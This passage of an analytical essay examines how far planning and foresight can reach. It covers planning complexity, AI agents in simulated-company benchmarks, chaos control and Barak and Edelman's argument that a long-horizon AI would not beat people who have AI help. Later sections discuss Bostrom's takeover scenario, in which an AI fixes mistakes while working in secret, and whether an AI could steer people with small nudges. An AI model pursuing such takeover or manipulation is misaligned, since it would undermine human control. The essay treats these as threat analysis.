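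But 1,000 situations is very few. Fifty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the café is open and whether the council has approved a new sign, can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about a quadrillion, which is too many for any manager to list in a table.

### The worst cases

Computer scientists study this difficulty with simple planning languages. In STRIPS, which dates from 1971, a problem consists of a list of facts, a goal and a list of actions. Each action requires some facts to be true and makes other facts true or false. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026) explains that a computer can therefore solve the problem with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size, and that every other problem solvable within such a limit can be translated into it.

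A little memory is enough because the computer can keep cutting the problem in half. To find out whether a plan of 1,024 steps exists, it tries each possible halfway situation and checks whether 512 steps can lead there and another 512 can lead from there to the goal. It checks each half the same way, reusing the same memory, so it only has to store ten levels of halving at a time. But this takes an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists expect that every method will need exponential time on the hardest cases, though nobody has proved it.

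The plan itself can also be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 64 disks and three pegs, the shortest solution has about 18 quintillion moves, although a child can learn the rule that produces each of them.

Chance makes planning harder still. According to *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, a plan that depends on what happens along the way often does better than any fixed sequence of actions, so the planner has more kinds of plan to consider. Even when the planner can always see the current situation, the general problem is EXP-complete, so its hardest cases provably need exponential time.

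### When the planner can't see everything

A parent can't directly observe whether a baby is hungry, and has to judge from its fussing and the time since its last feed. In problems like this, the latest observation isn't enough, and the planner may need the whole history. It can replace the history with a list of probabilities, such as 70% hungry and 30% tired, but the number of lists it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of possible situations.

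If there is also no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, as computer scientists proved in 1999. No program, however fast its computer, can always correctly determine whether some plan has a better than 80% chance of success. This remains true even if approximate answers are acceptable. No superintelligence could overcome this limit, but it has little practical importance because real plans have deadlines. A deadline leaves only finitely many plans, so a computer could in principle check them all.

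Planning with hidden information gets much easier when observations are informative. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, found a faster method for such cases, and Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, extended the result to a wider class. They assume that the true situation, whatever it is, can be guessed from a single observation with at least some fixed chance of being right. If that chance is 20%, the probability that the last 21 guesses were all wrong is less than 1%, so at least one was almost certainly right, though the planner doesn't know which. The planner can therefore make nearly optimal decisions by keeping track of the last 21 steps and the probability that each of those guesses was the most recent correct one.

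For a problem of size *K*, the time this takes grows roughly like *K* to the power log *K*. Ignoring constants, a problem of size 1,000 would take about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for a method that takes 2ᴷ steps. Even 10³⁰ steps is far too many for any computer, but the result shows that better information can make plans easier to find as well as forecasts more accurate. Dobson and colleagues note that a planner often can't change how the world works but may be able to observe it better, for instance by measuring how much milk the baby drinks.

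Golowich and colleagues also proved that no method could be much faster than theirs if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, was true. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcasts about the Topic*. Much faster planning methods may therefore exist, but the refutation does not itself provide one. The new 3-SAT algorithm takes time roughly proportional to exp(*n*/√log *n*). For a problem with a million variables, again ignoring constants, the exponent is only about a quarter of what it was, so the algorithm would still take far too long. The refutation does not affect Bylander's result, which never depended on the hypothesis.

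### Gwern's reply

Some writers use results like these to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't be much more capable than people. If the important problems get exponentially harder as they grow, a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger ones. For example, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more yes-or-no facts by brute force. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern answers that almost every step of this argument is doubtful.

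The main objection is that the proofs are about worst cases and exact answers, while a planner usually faces ordinary cases and can accept a nearly optimal answer. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 someone had found a world tour of 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Programs can also solve some large planning problems. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper in which a program took 14.5 seconds to find a 20-step plan for a satellite problem with 989,250 possible actions, not counting the time it took to translate the problem into logic.

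*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) makes a similar point about STRIPS. Planning programs work well in many areas despite Bylander's proof, and Bylander himself attributed this to their designers taking advantage of each area's structure.

Gwern also argues that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent", because one planner can be much better than another even when problems get exponentially harder for both. Go, for example, becomes extremely hard for both people and machines as the board gets larger, yet machines play it far better. A small advantage can also grow over many decisions. From the ratings of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and the best program of 2016, Gwern calculates that the program would win about 94% of games against him, but 99.8% of five-game matches (ignoring draws).

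A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Complexity no bar to AI* thinks this goes too far, because complexity is a decent guide to how hard a problem is, especially when it is measured for typical cases and approximate answers. An opponent may also be able to frustrate a planner by creating unusually hard cases, as the designers of secret codes do. Gwern mentions a similar effect in sorting, where one popular method is fast on ordinary data but very slow on a list deliberately chosen to be the worst possible.

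Still, Gwern is right that we can't conclude much from these theorems about whether AI could plan better than people. They also leave out what is probably the most important difficulty, which is that planners in the real world don't know exactly what their actions will lead to. A program that plans a route has an exact map, and the satellite program had a complete list of what each action would do, but a party planning to win an election four years away has nothing comparable.

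### How small errors add up

If every step of a plan has to work, and each works with probability *p* regardless of the others, then a plan of *n* steps works with probability *p*ⁿ. It falls to even odds when *p*ⁿ = 0.5, which gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Chance that each step works | Steps until the plan's chance falls to 50% | Steps until it falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 1 |
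| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible plan ten times as long. In a chaotic system, by contrast, measuring ten times more accurately only adds a fixed amount to the forecast horizon. Small improvements in a planner's reliability can therefore have large effects. A planner that goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step can attempt a plan of nearly 700 steps instead of 69.

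The calculation assumes that all the errors are avoidable. If one step depends on an election that nobody can predict, the whole plan has at most about a 50% chance of success, however carefully the planner carries out the other steps. But the calculation is too pessimistic if the planner can notice and repair mistakes.

Errors in the planner's model of the world build up too. Suppose the coffee chain's manager predicts each month's business from the month before. Each prediction has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and once one does, all later predictions are worthless too. On average, about 6% of the months in a one-year plan will have worthless predictions, compared with 25% in a five-year plan and 42% in a ten-year plan. The five-year plan is five times as long as the one-year plan but has about 20 times as many months with worthless predictions. If the model also magnifies small errors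 from month to month, as happens in a chaotic system, the predictions fail sooner.

Searching through more plans can make this worse. Suppose the manager compares 100 plans that would all earn exactly £50,000, using a model whose estimates are typically off by £10,000 in either direction. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about £75,000, because the manager picks the one the model overestimates most. With 10,000 plans, that figure rises to nearly £89,000. When plans differ in value, the search is useful, but the chosen plan will usually earn less than estimated. If a planner uses more computing power to search more plans with the same model, the shortfall will be larger. To benefit fully from the extra computing power, it also needs a more accurate model, especially for long plans, where the errors are larger.

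### Learning from a result that comes at the end

A planner can improve its model or its habits through experience, but this gets harder when the result comes long after the decisions. One reason is that the planner may never succeed by chance. For example, a lock might have a row of switches, each up or down, and open only when all of them are right. Someone guessing at random would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts with 10 switches, once in a million with 20, and once in 10¹⁵ with 50. If each switch clicked when it was in the right position, the person could set all 50 in a minute or two.

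It is also hard to tell which decisions caused the result. Suppose a business's yearly profit depends only on many decisions, each of which raises or lowers it by £1,000, and the owner sees only the total. To judge one decision, the owner could compare years in which it went one way with years in which it went the other, but the other decisions also vary and hide the difference. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a common statistical threshold, the owner would need about 36 years of results with 10 decisions a year, and about 4,000 years with 1,000.

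Chess and Go programs have learned from only the final result of each game, because they can play millions of games. A company can't try out thousands of five-year strategies, so people judge long plans by early signs, such as this month's sales. These signs can mislead. Research spending, for example, makes a company look worse for months before it makes the company better.

### 500 days as chief executive

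*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests how AI agents deal with delays like this. An agent is a language model that can take actions itself, here by writing and running programs. The test, released in June and updated in July, puts the agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software company, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the company's cash at the end, and the run stops early if the money runs out.

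The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large customers. It can search 19 tables of company data, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Research takes days or weeks and may yield little, rivals copy improvements, and the economy rises and falls. At the start of every week, the test erases the agent's record of its actions, except for a file of notes the agent keeps.

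Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
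| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and four went bankrupt in every run. These are each model's best results, so the typical ones were worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190.

The rule-based program sets its prices once and never changes them. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for one group of customers and $750 a day on advertising to them, and it buys more computer capacity as usage grows. It does no market research and doesn't use a language model.

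This comparison is unfair to the agents. The researchers tried 24 versions of the program on the same simulated market as the agents and reported the best one. The program also knew which advertising channel works best for its customers, which the agents had to work out. The result shows that a steady, simple plan was available that would have earned more than anything the agents did, but not that a simple program would beat them in an unfamiliar market. Chen and colleagues give a rough estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion. Nobody has carried out the plan behind that figure, but even if it is ten times too high, the agents had a great deal of room to improve.

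The agents failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million midway through one run and lost nearly all of it. Opus 4.7 cut its spending early and then mostly waited. Opus 4.8 quickly signed up many customers, but midway through its best run it had none left and was spending its remaining cash. Fable 5 kept revising its plans until the last weeks. The researchers also asked agents to forecast their own cash four weeks ahead. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors in the early weeks than three of the weakest models, so poor planning and poor forecasting went together, at least among those five.

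The length of the test can't be the only difficulty. When the researchers cut it to 50 days and told the agents so, none of the models they tried made a profit. That may be partly because investments take time to pay off. In its best 500-day run, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30, before it earned its $12.6 million. Competition also made the test harder, since one model did much better without rival firms.

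### Cheating clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from their failures and remember the lesson. An agent runs a company with $200,000 and eight employees for a simulated year, choosing which contracts to accept and who should work on them. About a third of the clients are cheats. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the amount they stated, so the company misses the deadline and doesn't get paid. The agent can discover which clients cheat only from its own record of failed contracts. It can see just the last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients to avoid.

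Five of the 12 models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million. The researchers compared the models with a greedy rule that always takes the best-paying contract, puts all eight employees on it, and never checks the client's history. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like this rule. It accepted 12 contracts from cheating clients, failed all of them, and ended with $394,000.

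In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never noted any client to avoid. Other agents wrote down the right lesson and then ignored it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted on turn 7 that it should do one task at a time and check first whether it could meet the deadline. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs. He and colleagues call this failure to act on its own notes a gap between reasoning and execution. But they had instructed agents to run several tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet was partly following instructions.

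Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. Even so, in one run it accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist, though it still finished with $750,000. An agent can still do well in this test after most single mistakes, so its chance of a flawless run is a misleading measure of how well it will do. If it got 99% of its turns right, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 turns without a mistake.

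### Eleven years as finance chief

EnterpriseArena is the only one of these tests with human players. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months. Each month, the agent can close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, ask investors and lenders for money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive. The score is mainly five times the final year's revenue plus the remaining cash, but a company that runs out of cash scores zero.

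Only 16% of the AI runs lasted all 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned bad. Two finance professionals survived and averaged $152.2 million, nearly double the best model's $78.8 million. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up a large reserve before the downturn. They seldom asked for money, but 75% of their requests succeeded, compared with 24% of the best model's.

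Many agents hardly did anything. GPT-5.4 looked around in the first month and then passed in 99% of months until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never closed the books, so it based them on poor information.

The human lead may be smaller than it looks. One of the best model's five runs scored zero, and the four that survived averaged about $98 million. Han and colleagues also had two finance experts check the simulator, including the full course of a simulated run. They describe these experts and the two human players in exactly the same way, as having more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience. If the experts were also the players, they may have known that a downturn was coming, because the simulated economy follows the same path every time.

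Surprisingly, the best model was a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored almost five times as much as the 397-billion-parameter model from the same family. With only five runs per model, some of that gap could be luck.

### A shop with tariffs and rumours

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used more runs and a fairer comparison. Its agents start with $80,000 and run a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. The products, prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. Tariffs change, rivals adjust their prices, some of the market news is false, and the shop pays heavy fines if it sells in a country without the right approvals.

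Fifteen models played ten times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with an average of $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5 came last with $20,856. About half of all runs lost money, and only four models never lost money. The best strategy designed by human experts earned $436,195. This program keeps updating its estimates of demand from its own sales and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders for new stock. It uses only information available to the agents, although its designers presumably knew the simulator better than any agent.

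Some of the agents' mistakes were in arithmetic rather than foresight. In one run MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country, although it had noted that delivery costs differed, and filled 98 of 142 orders at a loss. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its money. The agents also made some good recoveries. In one run GPT-5.5 had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold off the slow-moving products, stopped advertising, and wrote a new program to keep its prices above cost.

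### What a simulation can show

A model that does well in one of these companies may do badly in another. GPT-5.4 was one of the three best models in YC-Bench, with over $1 million, but didn't survive a single run in EnterpriseArena. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs. So the tests don't seem to measure one general ability to plan ahead. Results also depend on the program around the model. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside their developers' own coding tools than in the researchers' simple setup, apparently because they took fewer actions per simulated day.

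Scores are also rising fast. In CEO-Bench, OpenAI's best result went from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. All four tests used models from the summer of 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since. The failures described here are therefore not evidence of a lasting limit on AI.

In a simulation, researchers can give every agent the same market, or change one rule and see what happens. In Business Arena, they can also save the shop at any moment, return to it, and try a different decision. They can trace each gain and loss to the action that caused it, which they couldn't do from the final profit alone. This makes it easier to learn from results that come long after a decision. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash priced one product well enough to make 31.5% on an order, but lost 37% on another product because it badly underestimated the delivery cost.

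But a simulation follows fixed rules written by its designers. Chen and colleagues represent the product by numbers for its quality because they found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for a new one. They also left out security, fundraising and legal compliance. Han and colleagues note that their simulator may not capture rare shocks or irrational people. An agent in these tests can't invent a product that nobody has thought of, win over a regulator or bribe a supplier, and its rivals can act only in ways the designers foresaw.

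This limits what we can conclude from both good and bad scores. A rule that spends the same amount on the same customers every day can win in a simulation where that always works, but a real company that never changed its prices might soon be in trouble. An agent with a very high score might only have learned how one simulator behaves. Pan and colleagues checked for this by comparing sensible policies with careless ones and with attempts to exploit the simulator. In five areas, including pricing and tariffs, the sensible policy earned more. This is good evidence that their game rewards sensible business decisions, but it doesn't show how well those decisions would work with real customers and competitors.

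## Can a planner succeed without seeing far ahead?

The AI agents in the simulated companies could look at their sales and change their prices as they went along, instead of deciding everything on the first day. Correcting a plan as results come in is called feedback. Because of feedback, a limit on how far ahead a planner can predict doesn't always limit what it can achieve.

### A boat in a changing wind

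Suppose a boat has to follow a straight line, and each minute the wind pushes it about 10 metres to one side or the other at random. If the helmsman fixes every rudder movement before leaving, the pushes add up. Some cancel out, so the typical error grows with the square root of time, to 100 metres after 100 minutes and 1,000 metres after 10,000. A helmsman who can't predict the wind either, but checks the boat's position every minute and steers back to the line, will typically be about 10 metres off however long the voyage lasts.

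A helmsman who can see the next few gusts coming will do better still. Engineers combine feedback with short forecasts in receding-horizon control, which they use in robots, energy systems and the cooling of data centres. It repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Plan the best actions for the next few steps, using whatever forecasts are available.
3. Carry out only the first action.
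4. Observe again and make a new plan.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, worked out how many steps ahead such a planner needs to see. For the boat, their model looks like this:

next position = position + correction + wind

cost per minute = position² + correction²

The position is the distance from the line. Corrections have a cost because turning the rudder takes effort and slows the boat. With distances in units of 10 metres, their formula gives these average costs:

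| Minutes of wind the helmsman can foresee | Average cost per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| The whole voyage | 0.45 |

The first minute of forecast gives the helmsman 85% of the benefit of perfect foresight, and the first two give 98%. On a voyage a thousand times longer, he would need only about four more minutes of forecast to keep the total loss from limited foresight the same. Yu and colleagues proved that the value of extra forecasts also falls exponentially when an opponent chooses each gust, within limits, to do the most harm.

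The helmsman needs so little foresight because the boat responds quickly and corrections take little effort. If corrections took 100 times as much effort, the helmsman would need about 20 minutes of forecast, instead of two, to get 98% of the benefit. The proof also assumes that the forecasts are exact and that the boat's response is proportional to the correction.

When forecasts contain errors, looking further ahead can make a planner perform worse. In one set of experiments in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), planning 20 steps ahead worked best with the least accurate forecasts. Ten steps were too few, and performance worsened again as the planner looked 30 to 100 steps ahead. Still, a planner that keeps replanning can tolerate poor long-range forecasts. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021)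 proved that, for systems like the boat, the harm from a forecast error shrinks exponentially with how far ahead the forecast reaches.

### Nudging a chaotic system

The boat isn't chaotic, so a small error in its position stays small until the next gust. In the early 1950s, von Neumann hoped to control unstable processes with small pushes in the right places. The physicist Freeman Dyson answered in 1985 that chaotic motion is "generally neither predictable nor controllable". According to Dubé and Després (2000) in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, most people shared Dyson's view until 1990, when Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published a method in *Controlling Chaos* that worked much as von Neumann had hoped.

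A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, but it doesn't stay on any of them because the slightest error carries it away. Sooner or later it wanders close to each one. A controller chooses a useful path, waits for the system to come near it, and then makes a small adjustment on every pass to bring the system back to that path.

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate this with a simple rule:

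next *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

When *r* is 3.8, the number *x* jumps around chaotically between 0 and 1. If it were exactly 1 − 1/3.8, or about 0.7368, it would stay there forever. But each step multiplies a small error by about 1.8, so an error of 0.001 ruins the forecast within about ten steps. The controller can prevent this by changing *r* slightly at each step. If *x*\* is the value to hold, the formula is

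change in *r* = 3.8 × (2*x*\* − 1) × (*x* − *x*\*) / (*x*\* × (1 − *x*\*))

For an error of 0.001, the controller raises *r* by about 0.009, a quarter of one percent, which reduces the next error to less than 0.00001. The controller can hold the number in place for thousands of steps by repeating such changes.

One drawback is that the controller has to wait until *x* comes close enough for a small change to work. In this example, halving the largest change the controller can make doubles the average wait. Noise can also knock the system off its path, and then the controller has to wait again. Small nudges can only hold the system on a path that it could already follow. But the controller doesn't need the system's equations, because it can calculate what it needs from past measurements. Experimenters have controlled chaos in lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart.

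### Observation, speed and influence

A controller has to observe the system often, act quickly and have enough influence over it. With the rule above, each step of delay makes the required nudge 1.8 times larger, so a ten-step delay makes it about 360 times larger. For systems that move too fast for the controller, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, calculated each nudge one or more cycles in advance. The controller needs a forecast again in this case, but only a short one.

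A planner with enough influence over a system can sometimes control it without observing it. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it can stay upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. Andrew Stephenson discovered this in 1908, and Pyotr Kapitza explained it in 1951. For a light rod 20 cm long with a weight at the end, and a pivot that moves 1 cm each way, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. Nobody has to watch the pendulum or predict which way it will lean. But methods like this give less choice over the result. According to *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015), someone who applies vibrations or other pushes to a chaotic system without tracking its state can't choose which repeating path it will settle into.

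A planner can keep a system out of an unwanted state with corrections smaller than the disturbances acting on it. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a controller that kept a simple model of moving air, based on Lorenz's equations, from settling into a steady rotation. Corrections of up to 0.055 were enough, even though random disturbances could be as large as 0.080. The controller kept the system within a set of safe states instead of cancelling every disturbance.

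Some foresight is still necessary. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used the same equations with settings that make the system circle one of two "wings" and switch between them unpredictably, and tried to keep it on one wing. Every eight time steps, their controller took imperfect measurements and ran three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any forecast included a switch, the controller compared it with one that didn't and used the difference to choose its nudges. Nudges about 3% as large as the typical measurement error could keep the system on one wing for 8,000 steps, or more than 100 orbits. The method worked well with forecasts four orbits long but very rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than 2.5 orbits. Random nudges didn't work.

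*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more realistic simulation, in which a controller weakened a tropical cyclone by removing water vapour near the sea surface about 250 km from its centre. The controller intervened every hour for three days, using forecasts only one hour long. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 km², whereas an earlier study found that cooling the ocean would have to cover about 100,000 km². But the most localised version failed, and the successful ones would require cutting evaporation in the chosen places by roughly 25 to 50%. The controller also had hourly measurements from all over the storm, which no real forecaster has.

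These results show that some chaotic systems can be controlled, but not that anyone could steer a society with nudges. The clearest successes involve systems with a few variables, and in 2000 Boccaletti and colleagues still considered the control of patterns spread over space an open problem. A controller of people would also face opponents who react. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that opponents with much less intelligence than the controller can cancel its nudges if they observe and act faster. The commenter adds that if a manipulator has to keep correcting its influence on somebody's chaotic mind, a nature retreat might be enough to clear that influence.

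Another commenter argues that no agent can control more than it can predict. This is true of the immediate effects of an action, but not of the distant future. A helmsman must know which way the rudder turns the boat in order to steer, but can reliably reach port without being able to predict where the rudder will be an hour from now.

### Plans that depend less on forecasts

A planner can also choose a plan that works without a precise forecast. The coffee chain's ordinary lease would earn £80,000 if the rival café holds its prices and lose £150,000 if it cuts them. The lease with an early exit would earn £70,000 or lose £50,000. On average, the early-exit lease does better than the ordinary one whenever the chance of a price cut is above 9%, and it makes money whenever the chance is below 58%. So the manager only has to know that the chance is between 9% and 58%.

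Keeping this option open costs £10,000 whenever the café holds its prices. It may also make a price cut more likely, because the café knows that the chain can easily leave. A planner who gives up the option to retreat can sometimes deter a rival.

The manager could instead pay to find out how the café would respond. If the chance of a price cut is 40%, the flexible lease earns £22,000 on average. If the manager knew the café's response in advance, the chain would take the ordinary lease when the café was going to hold its prices and stay out otherwise. That would earn £48,000 on average (0.6 × £80,000), so the information is worth up to £26,000. A market stall might provide some of it, but a stall takes time and warns the café. It may also mislead the manager if the café would ignore a stall but cut prices in response to a shop.

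Money, skilled staff and allies are useful in many possible futures, so a planner can gather them before knowing exactly how to use them. Bostrom argued that AI systems with very different final goals would seek resources for this reason. But a planner that holds resources in reserve gives up the benefits of using them now. If a retail chain keeps £100,000 in a bank at 2% interest instead of opening a shop that would return 10%, it gives up £8,000 a year. Rivals may also notice the growing reserves and prepare.

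Other plans are robust, meaning they give acceptable results in many futures instead of the best result in one. Suppose a farmer's usual crop earns £100,000 in a wet year and £10,000 in a dry one, while a hardier crop earns £60,000 in both. The hardier crop earns more on average unless the chance of a wet year is above about 56%. In a wet year, though, it earns £40,000 less. It is also robust only against the futures the farmer considered, and a new pest could destroy it in any weather.

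### Winning 55% of the time

A planner may not need much foresight in any one contest if it can compete many times. The table shows the chance of winning most of a series of independent contests.

| Chance of winning each contest | Most of 11 | Most of 101 | Most of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

The average lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A side with half the advantage therefore needs about four times as many contests to be as likely to win most of them.

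This arithmetic fails when the contests share a cause. Suppose a side wins 70% of contests if its picture of the world is right and 40% if it is wrong, and the two cases are equally likely. It still wins 55% on average. But if the picture is wrong, it is wrong in every contest, so the side has only about a 50% chance of winning a majority of 1,001 contests, and adding more contests doesn't improve that chance. Forecasters who misjudged the pace of AI progress had the same problem.

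The size of each loss matters too. If one defeat is fatal, a side with a 55% chance of winning each contest has only a 0.25% chance of surviving ten. Even when no single loss is fatal, risking too much each time can waste an advantage. A gambler who wins 55% of bets at even odds and stakes 10% of their remaining money each time will typically have about 150 times their starting money after 1,001 bets. If the same gambler stakes 25% each time, they will typically lose more than 99% of their starting money.

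Opponents can also learn. If a side has a 55% chance of winning each contest, its chance of winning most of 1,001 contests is 99.9%. That falls to about 62% if the opponent learns to make the contests even after the first 100. The side would do better to save its advantage for the contests that matter most, but luck is less likely to average out over fewer contests.

### When corrections come too late

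Feedback can do harm when results arrive late. Suppose the boat is 10 metres to the right of its line and there is no wind. Each minute the helmsman tries to correct the whole error, but sees only where the boat was two minutes earlier. After three minutes the boat is 20 metres to the left, and after eight it is 40 metres to the right. Smaller corrections would stop these growing swings but take longer to bring the boat back. A helmsman who could work out the boat's present position from the old reading and the corrections made since would do much better. A delay therefore makes prediction valuable again, and a government that sees a policy's effects only after five years would need a far longer forecast than the helmsman.

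Feedback also can't repair an irreversible choice. A company that publishes a trade secret can't make its rivals forget it, however quickly it notices the mistake. Planners can often try something on a small scale first or wait until they know more, but waiting may itself be irreversible, as when a rival takes the only suitable site.

Actions that a planner can try only once are harder still. A general planning a landing can wait until the next morning's forecast is good, and can rehearse on a friendly beach. But the rehearsal won't show how the real defenders will react. Small risks in the untested parts add up, as they do over the steps of a long plan, and the general can't fix the weak parts and try again.

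In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI can correct many of its mistakes while it works in secret, although a mistake that exposed it could end the plan. Once it acts openly, people can respond, and it may not get a second attempt. It could rehearse in simulation, but the rehearsal would only be as accurate as its model of how people would react.

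## Would better foresight let an AI defeat people who have AI help?

People trying to stop a hostile AI would have AI systems of their own. This is the central point of a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and that someone may build an AI that carries out plans lasting years, but they doubt that such a system would beat people who have good tools.

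Their argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. A goal is short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits soon afterwards. Winning a chess game, writing software to a specification and designing a bridge all count. (The bridge has to last, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.) Raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, and so is taking over the world. The argument runs roughly like this:

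1. People lose control only if some powerful AI has long-term goals.
2. That AI would have to beat people who have powerful short-term AIs, such as programs that write code and find security holes. Beating people as they are today wouldn't be enough.
3. So AIs with long-term goals would have to be far more useful than short-term AIs in several key fields.
4. But better information processing helps less as the horizon gets longer, because the future becomes unpredictable for everyone.
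5. A long-term AI would therefore have little advantage in strategy, where it most needs one.

Barak and Edelman conclude that a company would gain much more from an AI engineer than from an AI chief executive. They also think safety researchers have focused too much on giving AI the right goals. If an AI that plans for the long term has no overwhelming advantage, people can also protect themselves with stronger defenses, such as software proven to be secure, and by making attacks take more resources than they are worth.

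### Predictability and skill

Barak and Edelman illustrate the fourth step with a sketch showing how predictable events are at each time horizon and how much ability a forecaster needs to predict them about as well as anyone could.

The main example is the weather, where a huge computer helps most a few days ahead. In the sketch, looking further ahead takes more ability until events become unpredictable. After that, a simple rule works as well as anything else and takes little skill to use.

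A commenter on the essay thinks the sketch's shape is slightly wrong. Even very chaotic systems usually have some hidden structure, so the skill needed for the best possible forecast probably keeps rising as the horizon lengthens. But the benefit of extra intelligence peaks at intermediate horizons, because at long ones even the best forecast is only a little better than a poor one. This version seems more plausible, and it still supports the fourth step.

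The middle range ends at different points for different subjects, which the sketch doesn't show. For weather it ends within weeks, but Tetlock's specialists on nuclear proliferation still clearly beat a simple rule when forecasting 25 years ahead. A planner could look for long-term plans that depend on the more predictable subjects.

### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI in its strategy. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve a measure that managers understand. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The managers make the decision and can check whether market share rises. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the adviser could even propose plans that no manager would have thought of.

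An AI chief executive would choose a whole long-term strategy with no short explanation. Barak and Edelman compare this to sacrificing a queen in chess, which may be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The early steps might not improve anything measurable, so the company would have to follow the plan blindly to benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such plans work in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

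This makes the AI chief executive too easy to dismiss, because human chief executives don't follow plans like that either. An AI in the job could make ordinary decisions faster, read every report in the company and change course daily. Barak and Edelman also considered an AI with a better "gut feeling" than people, but wrote that deep learning had produced no evidence for one. There is now some evidence, because Gemini ranked Kickstarter projects much more accurately than the managers did, although those results came within weeks.

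The two roles may also be hard to keep separate. One commenter asks how easily a person who takes advice from an AI could end up leaving the decisions to it. Managers who accept nearly all the advice because it is usually right aren't much of a check on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share Barak and Edelman's view of the fair contest, also warn in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a person who has to approve every AI decision will either approve them without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor.

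### Can short-term training produce long-term goals?

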